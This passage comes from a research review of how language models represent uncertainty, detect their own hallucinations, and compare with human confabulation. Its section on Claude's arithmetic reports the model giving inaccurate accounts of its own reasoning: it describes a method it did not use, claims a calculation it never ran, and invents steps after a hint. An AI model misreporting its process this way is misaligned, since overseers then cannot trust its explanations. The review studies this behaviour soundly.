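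The researchers single out four features. One was most active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993. Another was active when the model gave numbers that were slightly off, such as a date four years too late. A third was active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, and a fourth when it confused people such as Tolkien and Rowling. For each feature, at least nine of the ten examples with the highest activity were hallucinations.

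That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose these four from the top 50 for having hallucinations as their strongest examples. The score is also bound to be higher for features that promote whatever the model wrongly said. A feature that represents the year 1993 would score highly when the model wrongly answered 1993, but it might be just as active when 1993 was right. If few questions in the dataset have 1993 as their answer, the feature will look like a marker of error.

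*HalluSAE* describes its features as causal, but it calculates their scores from known right and wrong answers and counts only each feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. The researchers checked that their choice of layers was stable when they resampled the data, but they did not check this for their choice of features, and they report no interventions on the features. A simple intervention would be to suppress the "1993" feature both on questions where the model wrongly answers 1993 and on questions where 1993 is correct. If the feature is specific to the error, the model should still answer the second group correctly.

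## How models represent uncertainty and where the signal fails

A model might represent that it is guessing even if it has no neuron or feature that marks errors. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish, it is guessing, even though the answer is correct. If it repeats a misconception that appeared thousands of times in its training data, it is wrong without guessing. A signal of uncertainty should be present only in the first case, and a signal of falsehood only in the second.

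Uncertainty should be easier to find inside a model than the truth of an answer, because uncertainty depends only on the model, while truth also depends on the world.

### Probability, entropy and calibration

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. This can mislead because the model splits probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The measure also doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread over other answers.

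Entropy measures that spread. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gives all the probability to one answer has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads it evenly over 365 possible birthdays has an entropy of 5.9 nats.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Halving the confidence of every answer would make a calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged.

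### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024), measures entropy over meanings rather than over wordings. The researchers sample ten answers to the same question, and a language model groups two answers together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the probability of a meaning is the share of answers in its group, and the semantic entropy is the entropy of those shares.

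Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and six of its answers mean Paris, three mean Rome and one means Berlin. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of 2.30 nats. If all ten meant Rome, the entropy would be zero, the same as if all ten meant Paris.

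Semantic entropy also gives each question a single score, so in the example the six right answers and the four wrong ones all get 0.90. It can therefore show that a model is unsure about the capital of France, but not which of the model's answers are false.

Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulations" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, because they think it unhelpful to use one word for errors with different causes. The term excludes falsehoods that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

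Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed over exact wordings reached 0.691, and a probe trained to predict correctness from the final hidden state reached 0.687. The researchers infer that arbitrary errors are a major part of all errors, because the probe did worse even though it could in principle catch consistent errors too. This inference is weak because the probe may have been a poor detector, since probes of middle layers often do better than probes of the last one.

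The grouping step can also go wrong. When a model said in some answers that BSkyB's digital service launched in 1998 and in others that it launched on 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Consistent errors are a more serious problem. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the method won't catch them, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

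### Reading uncertainty from a single pass

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as producing one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run. For each question, they recorded a hidden state, sampled ten answers, and labelled the semantic entropy of those answers as high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

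The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 when applied at the end of the answer. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

Part of this success was inevitable for single-word answers, because the final hidden state at the end of the question determines the probabilities of the first token and so must contain the spread of possible answers. Sentence-length answers are more informative, because the first word of a sentence often reveals little about the answer. The probes still worked on these in two models with 70 billion parameters, often best in intermediate layers.

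Some high probe scores can be explained by the type of question. The BioASQ dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well on it by recognising such questions. To test whether the probe was tracking uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. The probe might have been responding to the new format, so an irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control.

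The probes also detected wrong answers. On the kinds of question used in training, they did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new datasets, their AUROCs were on average 0.02 to 0.11 higher than those of the correctness probes, depending on the model, though sampling ten answers still worked better. This fits the idea that uncertainty is a property of the model itself and that correctness probes partly learn which subjects the model is good at.

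### Predicting success from the question alone

If a model's hidden states encode whether it can answer a question, a probe should be able to predict, before the model starts answering, whether the answer will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each TriviaQA question, then subtracted the average for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. The position of a new question's hidden state along the resulting direction predicts whether the model will answer correctly.

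For comparison, they trained classifiers on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers could use a question's topic and wording but not the hidden states of the model that would answer it. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models. All the training was on TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Probe of the model's hidden state | Classifier of the question's embedding |
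|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the outside classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A probe's good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model represents its own uncertainty, because failure can often be predicted from the question alone. The probe did better on new subjects, transferring well to cities and birth years while the outside classifier lost much of its accuracy.

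Neither method transferred to GSM8K, but the probe had been trained on trivia, so hidden states may still contain advance signs of success on problems that need reasoning. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on programming tasks to predict whether a model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

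The trivia direction seems to track confidence or familiarity, since it gave low scores to some right answers and high scores to some wrong ones. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had some of the highest scores, while the actor Jim Carter's (1948) had one of the lowest. Among those it got wrong, A. A. Milne's had one of the highest scores, though the model was off by exactly ten years.

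Some models also replied "I don't know" without being invited to. These replies clustered at the low end of the direction, below the models' failed attempts to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted abstentions as wrong answers during training, which may partly explain why the probe learned to predict them. Still, the gap between abstentions and failed attempts suggests that these models abstain only when their confidence is very low.

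### How much of the prediction is about the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how much hallucination prediction relies on cues in the question. They used sBERT, a text-embedding model that has only 22.7 million parameters and contains very little knowledge. Given only the questions, it predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. The cues include the question's subject and whether it offers a choice of answers.

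On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, a probe of LLaMA's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.89, only 0.06 above sBERT. On subjects not seen in training, the probe fell to 0.70 and sBERT to 0.58. After similar controls on two other datasets with short answers, the gaps were 0.11 and 0.18. Seo and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of the model's awareness of itself. The estimate is rough, because AUROCs are not additive and sBERT may miss some features of the questions that LLaMA's hidden states capture. Still, the hidden states seem to carry some information about what this particular model can answer.

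Much of that information may already be visible in the output. When Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and looked only at the highest probabilities for the first token, the AUROCs on the three controlled datasets were 0.73 to 0.76. The probes, which use thousands of numbers, reached 0.70 to 0.73.

### Why answers vary

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task itself. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses because the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers.

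If a model is asked ten times to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and names each faction five times, its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, even though all ten answers are right. A model that gave one right answer five times and one wrong answer five times would get the same score.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how much this matters with 539 sets of three matched questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, another had several, and the third left out a detail the model needed. The researchers tried 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. They scored each measure by how well it worked for deciding which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is ideal.

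Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 on a mix of single-answer and incomplete questions. All 16 measures did worse in both harder conditions. Models looked too uncertain when a question had several valid answers and too confident when it was missing details. Part of the decline on the mixed set comes from the scoring, which counted any direct answer to an incomplete question as wrong, even if it happened to be right.

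The researchers could separate the causes because they had written the questions and knew the valid answers. If a model got a multiple-answer question right, they attributed any variation to the choice between valid answers, and if it got the question wrong, they attributed the error to missing knowledge. A user who doesn't know the answer can't make this distinction. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* therefore tries to estimate ambiguity separately and adjust the uncertainty score for it.

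This problem also affects probes trained on semantic entropy. If some training questions score high because they have many valid answers, the probe will learn to recognise those questions along with the ones the model can't answer.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Reading uncertainty from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. The best evidence from interventions comes from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters.

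Just before a model turns its hidden state into logits, it rescales the hidden state to a standard size. An entropy neuron adds a large contribution in a direction that has almost no effect on any token's logit. This makes the hidden state larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the logits. The logits move closer together, but their order stays the same.

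Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the entropy is 0.44 nats. If an entropy neuron halves the logits, the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The entropy rises to 0.83 nats, but the first token is still the most probable.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activity at its average, both with the rescaling free to change in response and with it held constant. Holding the rescaling constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

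"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" describes "token frequency neurons", which move a model's prediction towards or away from the frequency of each token in the training text. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move towards those frequencies, much as a person with no idea what comes next might guess a common word.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acted as a hedge against confident errors. When researchers capped its activity at its average, the model did slightly better on tokens it was already predicting correctly, but much worse where it was confidently wrong. The neuron was especially active in repeated text. When a 100-token passage appeared a second time, the model became very confident about each next token, and capping the neuron reduced the entropy by up to a further 70%.

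This is good evidence that models contain components that regulate confidence, but the neuron lowers confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. The tests were also on next-token prediction in ordinary text, where uncertainty may be about wording rather than facts. These neurons seldom change which token is most probable, so they would rarely alter the answer of a model that always chose that token. They can make a guess vary more between samples, but there is no evidence that they make a model abstain.

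### What post-training does to calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' confidence in the meaning of their answers matches their accuracy. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If the largest group had 30 answers, confidence was 60%. In over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models were no worse than large ones.

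Like Kalai and colleagues, they argue that pretraining should find any simple change that improves a model's predictions. One such change would be to lower a base model's confidence on questions where it is 70% confident but only 60% accurate. But the model writes one token at a time, so to make this change it must have some estimate, before it begins to answer, of how its answers will be distributed.

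Nakkiran and colleagues proved only parts of this argument but tested its main prediction. They gave Qwen2.5 base models a little extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone. Models that learned this more easily were better calibrated. Like a probe, this test doesn't show that the original model uses the information.

Post-training often breaks this calibration, usually by making models overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third, which was also trained to prefer some answers over others, was significantly worse calibrated.

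*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains why training by reward has this effect. A model that imitates examples learns to give answers about as often as they occur in the data, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning learns to give whichever answer earns the most reward. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance, and only right answers earn a point. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions earns 0.52 points on average, and one that always gives the first earns 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the second model, which looks completely certain, with a semantic entropy of zero, but is wrong 40% of the time.

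*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

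Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a reward for accurate confidence to the usual reward for correct answers. This substantially improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

Post-training may also distort a model's output more than its internal signal. Five of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied were post-trained, and their hidden states still helped predict success. But AUROC measures only ranking, so those results don't show that the internal signal remained calibrated.

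### What visible reasoning does to calibration

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this to disrupt calibration, because a model can't predict its answer to a hard problem until it has finished reasoning. They found that it did so on mathematical problems.

Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at each problem give the same answer and that answer is nearly always correct, the model's measured confidence is 60% while its accuracy is close to 100%. Post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a set of harder problems.

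When a model reasons before answering, its answers may vary because it makes mistakes in some attempts, even if it can usually solve the problem. A measure that uses varied answers to detect missing knowledge would give false positives in these cases.

### Lucky guesses and confident errors

Even a perfect signal of guessing would detect hallucinations imperfectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and another 100 with 50% confidence. It will make 10 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. Ranking its answers by uncertainty gives an AUROC of only about 0.74 for detecting errors, because half of the answers in the 50% group are right and a sixth of all errors are in the 90% group. So an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the signal of guessing is weak.

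This arithmetic fits the view that hallucination is ordinary generation, under which a correct guess should produce the same internal signal as an incorrect one. A check could also use the signal to withhold every answer in the uncertain group, which would remove 50 of the 60 errors. But it would remove 50 correct answers too, so a model that answers despite high uncertainty isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

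Errors without the uncertainty signal are harder to fit into either account. We should expect some even from a calibrated model, like the 10 in the example. Others recur on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues found this with confident errors about facts the models could state correctly.

Probes of hidden states may detect some of the errors that a model makes every time, as they did for finance questions in *Confidently Wrong*. To show that such probes detect more than question difficulty, researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers to equally hard questions that the model answers with equal confidence.

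## How far human confabulation matches model hallucination

A patient who claims to have gone to work yesterday and a chatbot that invents a birthplace both give a fluent, false answer without any sign of doubt. Their behaviour is similar, but showing that their errors also arise in a similar way, for example because a similar check has failed, requires evidence from inside both the brain and the model.

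| Feature | Patients who confabulate | Models that hallucinate | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the false content | Mostly real memories and habits assigned to the wrong time | Associations from the training text, or guesses with little behind them | Behaviour, and loosely mechanism for associated hallucinations |
| Subjects affected | Mostly the patient's own past, present and plans | Mostly facts about the world, especially obscure ones | Little |
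| Dependence on questioning | Some confabulate only when questioned, others unprompted | Every answer follows from some input | Behaviour, for provoked confabulation only |
| Selective damage | Injury can cause confabulation without the worst amnesia | No injury, but interventions can stop abstention and spare most knowledge | Partly mechanism |
| Early signal that marks the error | A proposed filter sorts memories within 300 milliseconds | Signals of familiarity before the answer and of its quality after it | Mechanism unproven |
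| Response to correction | Patients often resist it, though training can help | Models give way easily, even when they were right | Little |
| Awareness of error | Patients are often sure of false memories | An internal signal catches some errors, and reports of it are unreliable | Behaviour |

### Where the false content comes from

The psychiatrist who left her therapy sessions to see patients was acting on memories of her real career. The closest equivalent in a model is an associated hallucination, such as giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. In both cases, something learned correctly is misapplied. The parallel is loose because the psychiatrist was remembering an earlier part of her own life, whereas the model's link between Obama and Chicago doesn't record anything that happened to the model.

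Guesses such as "Portland" for Brenda Johnston are different, because the model has very little relevant information to misplace. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year. The old idea that people confabulate to fill gaps in memory fits these answers better than it fits most patients who confabulate.

Human confabulation and model hallucination tend to involve nearly opposite topics. The patient TA confabulated about the personal past and future but not about impersonal facts, which are what models mostly get wrong. Many patients admit when they don't know such facts, while a model may well guess. A theory about how people place memories in their own lives, such as Dalla Barba and La Corte's, doesn't apply to a model, because a model has no personal past to remember.

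Sui and colleagues also see a likeness in style. They used a classifier to score replies in three collections of dialogue from 0 to 1 for how story-like they were, and hallucinated replies scored higher on average in all three. But people wrote the replies in the first collection (0.62 for hallucinated, 0.52 for truthful), and the second mixed replies from people and models (0.66 and 0.56). In the third, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies, the difference was tiny (0.655 and 0.638). The evidence that models tend to tell stories when they hallucinate is therefore much weaker than the averages suggest.

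### Clinical types applied to a model

All of a model's hallucinations are provoked in the trivial sense that it produces nothing until it receives some text, but some prompts provoke them more directly. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) describes prompts that refer a model to a section that doesn't exist, and likens the results to provoked confabulation in patients. It suggests that models may "honestly believe" the section exists, but a model could follow such an instruction without believing anything.

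*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, goes further and applies Kopelman's two types to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, can write out its reasoning before it answers. The paper turns three clinical features into measurements:

- the entropy of the model's token probabilities, as a stand-in for how confidently it delivers the answer
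- an elaboration ratio, as a stand-in for how much of a story it builds around the answer
- the gap between its self-reported and actual confidence, as a stand-in for failed self-monitoring

These measures sorted 200 replies to TriviaQA questions into six categories. On 50 replies that the researchers also labelled by hand, the agreement was $\kappa = 0.71$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

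Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement were 25%, for example, a $\kappa$ of 0.71 would mean the labels agreed on about 78% of the replies, or 39 of the 50. That is substantial agreement, but 50 replies is only about eight per category.

With reasoning turned off, the model abstained on 69% of questions and got 3% right. With reasoning turned on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, and the paper classes 66% of its replies as confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). Reasoning seems to have made the model more accurate as well as less likely to abstain. It was right on about one in six of the questions it attempted with reasoning, compared with about one in ten without.

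However, the paper uses "spontaneous" and "provoked" differently from Kopelman, who distinguished confabulations by whether anyone prompted them. Every reply in the paper is prompted by a trivia question. The paper calls a wrong answer spontaneous if it is confident and elaborate, but a patient's spontaneous confabulation can be as plain as saying that it is time to leave for work. The patients who matter most to Schnider's theory also act on what they say, and a trivia test gives a model no way to do that.

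The behavioural measures can't show why the model stopped abstaining, because at least two explanations predict more answers and fewer abstentions. Reasoning may have helped the model recall some facts, or it may only have replaced the opening words that usually lead to an abstention, as Kazei's experiments on another small Qwen model would suggest. The same problem arises with patients, since the sentence "I went to work yesterday" could come from a failed reality filter, a poor search of memory or a habit mistaken for an event. Schnider and colleagues needed a special recognition task, brain scans and electrical recordings to argue for one of these.

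Researchers can at least compare the behaviour of people and models more fairly by giving both the same task. *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans* proposes a test designed for both.

### Damage and early signals

The best argument that human confabulation and model hallucination have similar mechanisms comes from damage that impairs one function while leaving others largely intact. In Schnider's patients, whatever marks a memory as out of date seems to have failed while much of memory still worked. Researchers can also disturb a model's decision to answer without destroying its knowledge, as Kazei did in Qwen. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found directions in hidden states linked to inventing facts about unknown entities. Shifting the hidden states along these directions changed the models' behaviour with little other disruption.

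Familiarity can also lead both confabulating patients and language models to give answers it doesn't justify. In Schnider's task, the patients wrongly accept drawings that look familiar. Similarly, Karpathy's familiar name seems to have led Claude 3.5 Haiku to offer a paper he didn't write.

A confabulating patient has lost a process that healthy people have, but a hallucinating model is working as its training left it, and some models may never have had a relevant check. In this respect, healthy people who falsely remember hearing "sleep" on a list are a better comparison than patients. The proposed filters also differ. Reality filtering concerns whether a memory applies to the present, while Claude's circuit responds to whether a name is familiar.

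Researchers have not found a clear counterpart in language models to the early brain signal that Schnider links to reality filtering. A model's hidden states at the end of a question predict whether it will answer correctly, but on familiar kinds of question the wording alone predicts this about as well. The stronger signals appear once the answer is complete, whereas reality filtering is supposed to act before a person recognises what a memory contains.

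### What correction changes

Confabulating patients often explain away contradictions, whereas models may give up even a correct answer when a user doubts it. Triviño and colleagues' treatment, which taught patients to think before answering and not to guess, is a fairer comparison.

Kim and colleagues tried something similar with the Llama and Gemma models they tested. When they told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of persistent errors, which no rephrasing corrects, fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of errors with an admission of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. But a single admission across all the wordings and settings was enough to remove an error from the persistent group, so the fall is less impressive than it looks.

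The instruction inviting abstention hardly changed the share of errors that rephrasing could correct (62% before and 64% after), so it produced abstentions and almost no new right answers. Triviño's patients improved by giving more correct answers rather than by abstaining more. Their treatment seems to have helped them retrieve or check memories they had, which an invitation to abstain doesn't do for a model.

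The remaining 4% are the closest behavioural match to a patient's firm false belief, because the models never expressed doubt even when invited to. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of these errors.

### The signal, its use and its report

Asking whether a model is "aware" of an error involves three questions: whether it has an internal signal that the answer may be wrong, whether that signal changes what it does, and whether it can report the signal in words. A thermostat has a comparable signal and acts on it, presumably without feeling cold. The experiments below neither require a model to feel doubt nor test whether it does.

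In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, to rate their confidence in their own answers, and tested whether the models worked out the rating only on request. The hidden state at the line break after an answer is useful for this test because it can draw on the question and answer but not on the request for a rating, which comes later.

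Shifting the hidden state at the line break raised or lowered Gemma's stated confidence. Copying that hidden state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the second question and its answer stayed the same. Shifting the hidden state just before the answer had no such effect. The hidden states at the line break also explained variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its finished answer before being asked to, and to use that evaluation when it states its confidence.

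Some errors are hard to detect from a model's internal activity or uncertainty. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made when choosing between two similar scientists. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and the best detector of this kind had 0.66. A detector given the scientists' full profiles reached 0.81.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four possible answers, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, more often when its earlier confidence had been low, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. GPT-4o therefore used its confidence, but far from fully. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so if it had answered only the 43%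 of questions on which it was most confident, it would probably have got about nine in ten right.

The same study shifted Gemma's hidden states along a direction towards low or high confidence. The abstention rate was 66.5% at the low end and 7.0% at the high end. This shows that the direction can control abstention, but the result partly follows from how the researchers found the direction. They compared questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions on which it hardly did. The direction will therefore contain some tendency to choose the abstaining option, whatever it contains about confidence.

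### Whether models report their own errors

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had models write true and false versions of 26,803 sentences and then judge whether each contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of its false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step first. The share of true sentences it wrongly flagged rose only from about 4% to 11%, so reasoning did more than make it flag more sentences overall. GPT-4 Turbo did about the same, while Llama 3.1 70B improved from 52.4% to 68.5%. All three models are now old.

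The bigger problem is that the researchers produced these hallucinations deliberately, by telling the models to write something false but plausible, such as that a Scottish musician came from Ireland. When the researchers removed the false word and had the model fill the gap, it chose the same word only 3.2% of the time, against 0.8% by chance. The test therefore measures how well models spot plausible falsehoods, most of which they wouldn't have produced on their own.

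Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied real errors in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, stated its confidence, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. It judged 98% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt, without outside help.

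Among the wrong answers, the hidden state at the line break predicted whether Gemma would endorse or reject each one with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 for its stated confidence and 0.48 for the probability of the answer's tokens. But the probe was predicting Gemma's verdict, which was wrong for 68% of the errors, so the high AUROC doesn't show that the hidden state held correct information that Gemma failed to report. On the questions where the verdict was wrong, the internal evaluation itself seems to have favoured the false answer, as we would expect from Lu's work on self-judgement, and a better readout wouldn't reveal any doubt.

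*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes the stronger case for a reporting failure. It cites tests of seven frontier models whose stated confidence was too uninformative to be a valid measure, and argues that an informative internal signal exists but doesn't reach the output. Gemma's stated confidence was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.74 for whether its first answer was right, so the failure depends on the model or on how researchers ask for its confidence. The argument also relies partly on internal evidence from Gemma and other open models, which may not apply to the seven frontier models.

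A confabulating patient may lack the signal, as Schnider thinks, or have one that doesn't affect behaviour. Neither a patient's conviction nor a model's confident tone is enough to tell these two problems apart.

### Claude's account of its arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found the same features in this conversation as when Claude was given only the sum, and those features didn't include that procedure.

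Claude's explanation of how it adds resembles the reasons that people invent, such as P.S.'s explanation for choosing the shovel. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learned to add by a separate process that produced no description of its method. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* calls explanations like Claude's a possible "structural analog of confabulation".

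Language models have behaved much like the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct answer came first in every example in a prompt. Models followed the pattern on new questions, then usually justified their choices without mentioning position.

The likeness goes slightly beyond behaviour, because both explanations seem to come from general knowledge of what would make sense rather than from the process that produced the choice or answer. But P.S. had lost a connection that healthy people have between the two halves of the brain, while there is no reason to think that Claude ever had access to its own method of adding. The evidence about Claude also comes from a single sum, traced in a simplified copy of the model.

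Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, though the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to it. Participants in choice-blindness experiments also invent reasons for a result someone else gave them, but they believe they chose it themselves. Nothing in the traces shows that Claude has a comparable belief.

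### Introspection that the prompt can explain

A model can report accurately on itself using only the visible text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The report has to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone couldn't reveal. It also has to come from a representation of another representation, such as one that marks an answer as a guess.

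Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B predicts such labels well above chance, but this may not require access to its own activity, because simple classifiers did as well or better using only the initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

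The second kind of experiment is harder to dismiss. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to Claude's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes noticed it, and they rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. Lindsey accepts that apparent introspection is often an illusion, but concludes that some of these reports depend on internal states.

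Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a particular concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When given a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish that from an injected thought. Both may have been detecting only that something was unusual. This doesn't show that Claude would fail, because the researchers couldn't test the model Lindsey used, which wasn't available outside Anthropic.

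*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that other evidence is mixed. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate behaviour is rarely enough to establish introspection, and calls for evidence about the underlying process.

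*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four requirements for an introspective report: it must be accurate, it must change if the internal state changes, it must not be inferred from text the model has already written, and it must come from a representation of the state itself. Claude's account of how it adds fails the first. Gemma's stated confidence meets the second, since it changed when researchers altered the hidden state. It may not meet the third, because Gemma forms its evaluation by reading the finished answer. Gemma also rejected wrong answers it hadn't written more reliably than its own wrong answers, so it may be judging its answers much as it would judge anyone else's.
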